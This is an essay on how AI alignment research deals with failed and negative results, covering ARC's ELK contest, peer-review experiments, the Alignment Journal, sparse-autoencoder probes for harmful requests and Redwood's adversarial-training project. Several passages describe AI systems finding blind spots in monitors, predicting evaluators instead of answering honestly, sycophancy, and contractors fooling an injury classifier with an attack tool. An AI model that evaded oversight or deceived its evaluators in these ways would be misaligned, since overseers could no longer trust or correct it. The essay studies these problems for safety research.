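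The disadvantage of rejecting a proposal because it could fail is that the failure may be rare. In the discussion of *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story about failure is compelling enough for him to go back and look for a new method. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise, which he called "a pretty low bar". ARC told entrants that the situations in its counterexamples might never come up in practice. A builder who has to answer every counterexample may abandon a simple scheme that would usually have worked and end up with an elaborate one.

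*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that something is searching for your mistakes. If one window in a hundred is unlocked, a burglar who tries them all will find it, but a falling branch will probably hit one of the other ninety-nine. A misaligned AI looking for a way past its overseers is like the burglar. The training process is more like the branch because it isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might find.

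In ARC's vault example, training selects the reporter but isn't aimed at selecting a simulator, so the important question is how often it would select one. ARC's counterexamples don't show this. Once a reporter is in place, though, the AI searches a huge number of plans for those that score well, and if the reporter has a blind spot, the search is likely to find it. The worst-case standard is therefore easier to defend for this search than for training.

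Another reason to try to solve the worst case is the one cryptographers give for assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message: a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. Such a method is worth looking for even if the assumption is usually false. This does not justify discarding everything that falls short, and Christiano did not propose to do so. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experimental work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on in parallel.

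In 2022, ARC told entrants that better training data would probably not be enough, and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure as well as its answers. A later proof supports this judgement. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such feedback cannot distinguish an honest agent from one that predicts its evaluators' verdicts, because the two behave identically as long as the evaluators are right. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a strategy of this kind that produces an honest agent nine times in ten.

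Experiments can provide some evidence about those odds. Some contest proposals involved training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, then asking it for the judgement of an evaluator better than any in the data. Some versions labelled each judgement with the evaluator's level. ARC objected that the model might simply learn how the training data was produced, and behave badly when given a level absent from that data.

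In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a small language model. The model saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. Training rewarded it by varying amounts for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label in each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the final test, the researchers used a label that had not appeared in training, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

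With the labels, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent without them. Shuffling the labels so they no longer matched the rewards removed the benefit. But the average covers nine runs that differed only in their random starting point. Six learned to follow the labels, and three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

In a second test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted writing. Labels describing the slant raised the model's even-handedness score from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, still below the 82.0 per cent scored by the original model, which was not trained on that writing.

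These results make it harder to dismiss the whole family because of a counterexample, since a related method helped in most runs. They do not answer ARC's objection, because anyone can check a one-digit addition, and ARC was worried about tampering that even the best available evaluator would miss. The method also failed in three of nine runs for no visible reason, which would worry someone who insists that a proposal work in the worst case.

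Simple methods for drawing out what a model knows show a similar pattern. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3-32B, a censored model that gave false information in 37 per cent of its responses. Having the model continue a piece of text, instead of answering in a chat, raised its honesty score from 42.8 to 62.9 per cent. An uncensored comparison model scored 94.0 per cent, and one of the other methods made Qwen3-32B slightly less honest. Rejecting every method with a known failure would have meant losing a useful gain of 20 points. But the researchers could measure that gain only because they already knew the facts the model was hiding, which nobody knows in the vault example.

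## What does formal peer review add?

ARC attacked the ELK proposals and also decided which attacks had succeeded. Formal peer review leaves that decision to outsiders. A journal editor or conference organizer asks several researchers to read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. Even a paper that would have drawn no comments on a forum therefore gets a few readers who have to respond to it.

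### How conferences choose papers

Machine-learning researchers mostly publish at conferences rather than in journals. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of the largest conferences, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), chose papers in 2021. Authors submitted anonymous papers by 28 May. Area chairs, who each look after a batch of papers, recommended reviewers, and by early August almost every paper had at least three reviews. Authors then had a week to reply before the reviewers discussed the paper. The area chair recommended a decision, and more senior chairs helped settle borderline cases. Authors heard the result on 28 September, four months after submitting. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 papers, about a quarter, and paid none of its more than 8,000 reviewers.

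NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers but kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. If a reviewer found a serious flaw in an alignment method, the next team to think of it would probably never see the objection.

Conceptual arguments and negative results fit this system badly. Many machine-learning papers propose a new method and show that it scores higher than existing ones on a standard test, called a benchmark. A conceptual argument has no score to report, and a negative result means that the method scored poorly. The founders of the Alignment journal also complain that conferences value short-term capability gains over long-term understanding and often do not support work outside conventional computer science.

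The founders are setting up a competing venue, so they have a reason to stress these faults. But the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which serves a different branch of machine learning, describes a related problem. When a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, the choice depends on who is available, not necessarily on who knows the subject. In October 2026 the journal began taking papers year-round so that its editors could pick more suitable reviewers. Poor matching is a particular risk for alignment proposals, because many known objections appear only on forums that an available reviewer may never have read.

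### Two committees, one paper

The chairs of NeurIPS have twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, in which the chairs sent about a tenth of the 2014 submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues ran a larger version in 2021. They gave two copies of a randomly chosen tenth of the papers to different reviewers and chairs, who did not know about the duplication. The authors did know, and answered each set of reviews separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw.

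| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The lottery figures assume that each committee accepts papers at random with probability p. The probability that one committee accepts a paper and the other rejects it is then 2p(1 − p). In 2021 p was 0.227, so random committees would have disagreed on about 35% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351). The real committees disagreed less often, but if NeurIPS had repeated the whole process with new reviewers, about half the accepted papers would have been different.

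Some disagreement is unavoidable because many papers are borderline. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go either way, and if those cases count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0 per cent. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees reached opposite decisions. Choosing fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary. One set of committees picked 29 papers for a talk or other special presentation and the other set picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both.

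In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same submissions. The second committee would have accepted 14.9 per cent of the papers that the first rejected, compared with 22.7 per cent if acceptances were random. Rejection is therefore only weak evidence against a paper, and a team whose alignment paper NeurIPS rejects should be slow to drop the idea.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to find the source of the inconsistency by splitting each reviewer's score into the quality that all the paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that particular paper. After they removed the effect of harshness, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27 in their model).

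They also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure attention, and an alignment method that does not work can still be cited often.

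Neither experiment could detect a bias that reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree and both be wrong, for example if both chose papers by their number of references. If nearly all reviewers disliked negative results, both committees would reject them and the experiment would record agreement. A second committee did give NeurIPS another chance to catch mistakes. In 2021 the conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted them.

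### The case for publishing negative results

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that reviewers do share such a prejudice. Conferences ask reviewers to judge a paper's novelty, significance and relevance, which are hard to measure, so reviewers instead look at whether the method beats the best existing score. They admit that venues have rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results.

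Karl's team separates new methods that fail to beat existing ones from established methods that do worse than people expected. Papers about the failures of established methods are easier to publish, and some have been very useful. In 1994, for example, Bengio and colleagues analysed why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, were hard to train. Three years later, other researchers introduced long short-term memory, a design that addressed this weakness. An alignment proposal that fails its first test is usually a new method, so a paper about it is harder to publish.

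The main argument for publishing these failures is that it helps other teams avoid spending time and computing power on the same ideas. Karl and colleagues also doubt that good scores lead to useful methods. They cite a review of machine-learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The review identified 2,212 relevant studies, examined the 62 most promising and found no clinically useful model.

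One objection is that a new method may fail because of bad tuning or a programming error, which reveals little about the idea. Karl and colleagues reply that careless tuning also produces false successes, and that reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases. That is reasonable, but failure is harder to establish than success. One sound experiment can show that a method works somewhere, while showing that it does not work requires trying many of the settings a critic might suggest.

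Their definition of a negative result does not help with this. It covers any experiment that fails to show a significant improvement, so a single run on mislabelled data would qualify, even though such a failure is inconclusive. They partly make up for this by advising reviewers to ask how surprising the failure is, how well the authors explain it, and whether others can easily use the code. They also suggest that reviewers make a first decision before seeing any results, as some journals in other fields do with registered reports.

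Some venues already accepted negative results when Karl and colleagues were writing. NeurIPS hosted a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", which in 2023 was about the failures of large general-purpose models, and language processing researchers had their own workshop on negative results. But an online journal for negative results had seen little activity in recent years, and nobody had followed up a 2011 special issue.

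### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine-learning conferences have no reliable way to correct the record after publishing a flawed method as a success. A journal can print a correction or force a retraction, but a conference leaves the decision to the authors.

Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for a common procedure in which a model writes several answers and a scoring system picks the best. The formula was meant to give the exact distance between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary answers. Later papers relied on it to study what happens when a system is optimized too hard for an imperfect score. Other researchers then proved that the formula gives only a loose upper limit. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues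 know, nobody has checked whether the correct distance changes the original findings.

Many corrections never reach the formal literature. One researcher found that a paper had compared a new training algorithm with a badly tuned version of a standard one, which made the new one look better. The researcher reported this only on Twitter because they thought the field would not value a publication about it. Even a formally published critique can go unnoticed. A reply in the online journal Distill to a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) has received 2 per cent as many citations as the original.

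Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Reviewers would check that a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim of an influential paper, and aims to improve the record rather than punish anyone. The original authors could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to their paper. NeurIPS similarly created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because the usual criteria did not suit them.

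Some important refutations already get through peer review. One paper that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning won an award. But reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticised, and a few have ties to its authors. The refutation itself may also be wrong. Critics of one defence against adversarial examples later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

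Some existing outlets do part of this job. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research invites reproducibility studies, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has its own conference. Both focus mainly on whether others can get the same result. A new track could also accept papers arguing that an experiment is repeatable but does not support the conclusion its authors drew.

For alignment, the track would help most with trained methods. It would cover papers from machine-learning conferences, so it would exclude an influential proposal on LessWrong. A refutation also needs a definite claim to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, an algorithm whose inventors called it private without defining privacy. Carlini complained that nobody could ever publish an attack on it, because there was no definition to break. Vague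 alignment proposals are hard to refute for the same reason. ARC avoided this problem in the ELK contest by specifying in advance what would count as a failure.

### Proceedings for alignment research

Some alignment researchers have started their own venues. ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical approaches to alignment, first met in Berkeley in August and September 2024, with about 120 people. The first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD contained nine papers and came out more than eight months later, a delay its editors called "silly". They had assigned each submitting author two randomly chosen papers to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise, a fault critics also find in large conferences. Still, the editors were pleased with the quality of the papers. They had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they received enough.

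For the next conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, they aimed to finish reviews within two months. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 if the reviewer wrote a public summary of the paper. The founders of the Alignment journal put the cost at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the summary. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards. Their pay did not depend on those answers, which may explain the difference, but the approaching conference may also have hurried the first reports.

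### How the Alignment Journal reviews papers

In 2026 a team with support from ILIAD announced a permanent journal. Donors fund it, and it is free to read and publish in. Its founders want to combine the speed of a forum with the thoroughness of a good academic journal.

The people running the Alignment journal think an ordinary journal wastes most of what its reviewers learn, because readers find out only that it accepted the paper. They therefore plan to print a "reviewer abstract" next to the authors' own, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who might want to read it.

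The ODYSSEY papers show how much formal peer review can add. *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence* studies a simplified predictor that divides a limited capacity between skills for single tasks and skills that help with every task. Its abstract reports that general abilities emerge abruptly once the predictor is large enough. In the reviewer abstract, Rif A. Saurous warns that nothing in this model learns, that the paper does not explain why so many general skills appear suddenly, and that it is unclear how far to believe the model.

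Authors can ask for changes to a reviewer abstract. If they cannot agree with the reviewers and editors, they may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing. The journal also publishes no reviewer abstract for a paper it rejects. Its website lists papers under review, so outsiders can guess that a paper that disappears from the list was unsuccessful, but they will not learn why.

The journal's founders describe the process as semi-confidential. Reviewers are anonymous during the review, and their discussion with the authors is private. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default, and they can choose to sign the reviewer abstract. Anonymity lets a junior researcher criticise a senior one without fear of reprisal. But it also protects careless reviewers, and the founders concede that someone could unfairly get a good paper rejected without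 readers knowing who did it.

The journal also pays its reviewers. In spring 2026 the founders published a draft formula with base pay of $100 plus $20 a page, and an excellent review would earn double the base. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finish before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, the base would be 100 + (20 × 20) = $500. A standard review delivered a week early would earn 500 + 100 = $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early, by the reviewer who also writes the abstract, would earn (2 × 500) + 200 + 300 = $1,500.

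Under this formula, an editor on a tight budget would have a reason to prefer short papers. The founders think this can be appropriate, since long papers take more of a reviewer's time. Some well-qualified people, including most staff of the British government's AI Security Institute, cannot accept the money. The journal would let them give it to a charity instead, which is a weaker incentive. When the founders published the formula, they had not yet paid the ODYSSEY reviewers or asked for their opinions of the scheme, so they had little evidence that payment would improve reviews.

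AI could take over some of the work. The Alignment Journal is developing tools that look for checkable errors in new submissions and suggest reviewers. It may also give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, but only after they have written their own, so that the AI report does not influence their first impressions.

Other venues have tested AI on a much larger scale. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, to each of 22,977 submissions. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. But the AI was weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said it had changed their evaluation. More capable models have come out since, but a reviewer of a conceptual alignment proposal has to judge both novelty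 and significance.

In a separate trial at the ICLR conference in 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 human reviews and sent reviewers private feedback when a comment was vague or raised a point the paper had already addressed. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 per cent revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time.

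### Which failures the journal wants

The Alignment Journal explicitly invites negative results and says that it would like more of them. It names four kinds:

- theorems showing that something is impossible
- counterexamples to guarantees that someone has claimed
- refutations of published results
- attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the authors can explain

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about inferring what people want would belong to the first kind. The last kind is more unusual, and could lead people to publish work they would otherwise abandon without explanation. A researcher who spent a year looking for a mathematical definition of agency and worked out why the approach could not succeed would have something to submit.

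The journal is much less open to failed experiments. Its editors reject some papers without review, such as those on training techniques that lack a principled basis and rely mainly on performance figures. They also turn away most benchmarks, evaluations of a model's abilities or tendencies with no theoretical advance, and studies of a model's internals that make no formal claim about what the findings can establish. Papers on attacks and defences must engage with theory, surveys must offer a deep synthesis, and essays on a research agenda must make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

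A submission should make a claim that matters beyond any particular model or dataset. A careful study showing that flattery training does worse than a one-sentence instruction could save another team a year's work, but an editor would probably reject it under this standard unless the researchers could draw a more general lesson from the failure.

Soon after announcing the journal, its founders said they did not yet plan to support replications of experiments because they wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. One founder, speaking personally, expected publication bias to be less of a problem in foundational work than in experimental psychology or economics, but was interested in evidence to the contrary.

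For proofs, this is plausible. If twenty teams try to prove a false theorem, none of them will succeed by luck. But theorists can still leave a misleading record, because someone who finds a proof will publish it, while someone who looks for a year and finds nothing usually has no paper to write. Readers then see where a mathematical programme worked but not where people got stuck. The journal's invitation to explain failed formalisations helps only when researchers know why the formalisation failed.

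Neutral judges may also be hard to find in such a small field. The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a long-running mathematical research agenda. Christiano and Irving, who proposed ELK and debate, are on the advisory board. Advisers do not normally handle papers, but one may act as an ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

*The Alignment Journal* at first took papers by invitation. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could submit. At that point its website listed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewers yet, and no published papers.

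Three of the four are mathematical. One is about when a panel of AI systems can safely approve another AI's actions even if no member is aligned. Another works out when an agent could pass an idealised test of its values and still cause a catastrophe. A third extends a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their surroundings. The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, covers 23 approaches to controlling superintelligent AI, including debate, interpretability and shutdown buttons, and concentrates on their limitations. It resembles the list of bad solutions that one LessWrong user had asked for, although its authors consider several of the approaches promising.

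## What do published failures look like?

The Alignment Journal rejects most failed experiments, but researchers can describe them on a forum. Redwood Research did so in 2022 to correct its own optimistic account of a project. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did so in 2025, after a tool it had put a lot of work into performed worse than a much simpler one. An independent researcher posted a short list of side projects that had mostly failed.

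### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. These numbers may contain the information that a request is dangerous, but people can't read it directly because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activations in a form people may be able to read.

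The SAE converts a list of activations x into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from z. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. A sentence involves only a few of the many concepts a model knows, so researchers hope that each entry of z, called a latent, will come to stand for one concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, recall that Anthropic found a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in one model and used it to make a chatbot bring the bridge into every answer.

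A linear probe is the simpler alternative. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign that the concept is present. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples, so someone has to choose the concept in advance. An SAE needs no labels and might find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against one. In a post from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some practical task easier. The team chose the task of detecting users who want help with something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals.

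The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. It then tested them on 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts also contained alarming text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters, which does not require answering it.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that can use every activation may learn accidental patterns in its training data that may not hold elsewhere. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn them.

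They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

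The team suspected that it had handicapped the SAEs by training them on general text instead of chatbot conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also fed a linear probe the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. The probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the original SAE had discarded some of the information the probe used.

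SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, although the team thought it might have found the clues by other means.

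These checks make the result a fairly clear negative one. A simpler method performed better, and the obvious alternative explanation accounted for only part of the difference. It is less clear why the SAEs did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one that these particular SAEs failed to learn. The first explanation would be a problem for the whole approach, while better training might fix the second. Smith and colleagues guessed that several causes contributed and wrote that fundamental and fixable problems are extremely hard to tell apart.

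The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and try other directions, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it did not call them useless or tell others to stop working on them.

The team described the post as a set of snippets that it "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". LessWrong's moderators still featured it prominently on the site and praised it for reporting negative results without exaggerating their implications. Several formal papers have since cited it. A forum post can evidently bring a failure to the wider field's attention, at least when a well-known team is writing about a popular method.

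### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A result from one task could reflect an unlucky choice of task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler ones on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players' names to guessing whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The team presented the results at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

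They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve results for a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation examples, and uses it on new data. With plenty of good data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

The researchers then looked for conditions that might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much more common than the other, and flipped up to half the labels at random. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on text translated into French because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

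Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat simpler methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets when both used only the end of each text. Letting the SAE probes use the whole text raised this to 19.6 per cent, but the simpler methods were still limited to the end. When the simpler methods were also given a good way to use the whole text, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent. A team that stopped before this last comparison could have published an encouraging result in good faith.

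An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the study's baseline was too weak, or that its single dataset happened to suit SAEs, but they could not check because they did not have the data.

They also remark that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks, and cite only two. Publication bias could explain this, but the paper also supports a more innocent explanation. Most earlier researchers judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately the SAEs rebuilt the activations, so few ran a comparison that SAEs could lose. Nobody has counted how many comparisons went unpublished.

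The paper is not fully independent of DeepMind's post, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both. But the DeepMind team also cites negative results from other groups, including Wu and colleagues. According to Peng and colleagues, Wu's group compared methods for making a model mention a chosen concept and found that simply asking the model worked better than using an SAE.

### Good scores from random parts

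The indirect measures turned out to be unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 chosen features, so the correct features were known in advance. In the more realistic setting, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would normally look respectable. But three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, chiefly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

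The researchers also trained SAEs on a real model while preventing some of their parts from learning properly. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. If the usual tests detect real concepts, these restricted SAEs should score badly.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Can another AI describe what a latent responds to? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
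| Can a few latents identify a chosen concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can changing latents alter one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Stricter restrictions lowered scores further. When the directions were random and completely fixed, scores for altering facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning clearly contributes something. But an SAE can still get close to the best scores while staying near its random starting point.

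*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper at ICLR 2026, similarly reports that SAEs often received similar scores whether the language model under study was trained or had random weights. A random model has learned no concepts, so a high score does not prove that an SAE has found any.

These results help to explain how a method can score well for years before anyone publishes a serious failure. If the usual tests rarely produce a bad result, this can happen without anyone hiding anything. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that anyone proposing a new design should first show that it clearly beats the random versions.

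### What exactly had failed?

Some researchers accepted DeepMind's numbers but disagreed about what they meant. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with a readable latent for every concept in the model, might not have outperformed the alternatives. He thought the experiment tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

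Marks therefore thought that some of the evidence should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. If a simple classifier can detect harmful requests, there is less need to understand the model's internals for that purpose, with an SAE or any other method. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this point, writing in its post that it was unsure, in hindsight, whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

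Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one reason for the team's decision. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, researchers kept finding technical faults in them, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He also thought a method meant for practical use has to work on tasks people care about, and that falling short is a problem whatever the cause.

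Another reader objected that the team had started with a human concept of harm and looked for it in the model. The model might use a slightly different concept, which matches the human one 98 per cent of the time. An SAE that found the model's concept would score worse than a probe trained on human labels, even though it revealed more about how the model works. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse.

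These objections weaken the claim that SAEs fail to find a model's real concepts, a claim the experiment could not test directly. They weaken the decision to spend less time on SAEs less, because that decision depended on several disappointing results and on what else the team could be doing. A co-author of the post later largely agreed with Marks, and described SAEs as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, similar to clustering methods.

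A commenter in the discussion described a 2023 project they had worked on, which compared simple ways of finding and changing concepts in a model. The project found that subtracting the average activations of one group of examples from those of another worked very well. The results appeared only as a single figure in a much longer paper, where people choosing a baseline for SAEs were unlikely to look. In hindsight, the commenter thought the results should have had a paper of their own.

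### Where SAEs have been useful

Peng and colleagues think the task explains why some results were good and others bad. SAEs do badly when someone already knows which concept they want to detect, strengthen or remove, because more direct methods exist. They do better at finding out which concepts matter.

In one example, researchers trained an SAE on a large set of news headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted how much attention each headline had received, and used them to suggest hypotheses about what attracts readers. A linear probe cannot do this, because someone has to choose the concept beforehand. Anthropic researchers have used related methods to study which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem.

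This is a sensible way to keep part of a failed proposal, but Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing the results. They base it mainly on two positive studies, one of which Movva led. The DeepMind author who compared SAEs to clustering also noted that it was unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that need fewer resources, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

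DeepMind continued some work on SAEs. In December 2025, it released a large collection of SAEs and related tools for all ten models in its Gemma 3 family. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's post about the release, repeated that fundamental research on SAEs remained a low priority. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attribute the release to a "surge of recent work" using SAEs to study how models do complex tasks. They trained the new SAEs further on conversations and discouraged latents from responding too often, both similar to techniques the team had tried in its March post. The release is good evidence that other researchers wanted the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools make models safer.

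### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood's project had a less definite outcome. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that continues stories and a classifier that rejects any continuation in which someone gets hurt. The injuries stood in for catastrophes, which a future AI system would have to avoid every time. The team hoped to make the classifier extremely reliable through adversarial training, in which people look for injuries it misses and researchers add these examples to its training data.

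Without a filter, about 2.4 per cent of continuations contained an injury. The classifier reduced this to about 0.003 per cent before adversarial training, because the team had set it to reject anything remotely doubtful. After adversarial training the figure was 0.002 per cent, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 0.003 per cent figure came from only two failures in about 100,000 test examples.

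The team therefore also measured how hard it was to fool the classifier on purpose. Contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes to make an injury less noticeable. They took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one.

Redwood's first blog post presented this as progress towards methods that might substantially reduce the risk of an AI system deceiving its developers. A reader asked whether the project had worked, because they had hoped for far more than a doubling of the attackers' time. One of the researchers replied that they had made some real progress but had wanted much more.

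Redwood later published a follow-up that was much more critical of the project. The team said the tone of the first post had been too positive, regretted giving a misleading impression, and added a note to the original. The follow-up also described new tests, including one in which a team member used the attack tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this text a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury and would have let it through. Ziegler and colleagues had found in an informal experiment that the tool made contractors ten times as fast, but a more careful comparison reduced that estimate to about twice as fast.

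The team had clearly missed its goal, but it did not think it had shown a negative result for adversarial training, because mistakes in the training process could explain the failure. The follow-up suggests several possible mistakes.

| Possible reason for the failure | Evidence | What the team could try |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier was too small. | It failed to learn from about 6,000 adversarial examples, and still passed over 99 per cent of the tool-assisted ones in a validation set. | Use a larger model. |
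| The team retrained it too rarely. | It updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. | Retrain after every small batch. |
| The examples were too mild. | Contractors had to get the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries. | Reward them for finding blatant ones. |
| The task was unsuitable. | The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas the team was worried about AI systems skilled enough to cause harm deliberately. | Choose a task in which causing harm takes skill. |

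Adversarial training might also be unable to provide the reliability Redwood wanted, however well it is done. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from those in the table. Another team could drop the method, or repeat the project with a larger model and more frequent retraining, and either choice would be consistent with the evidence. Redwood still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, although later critics found the failure unsurprising.

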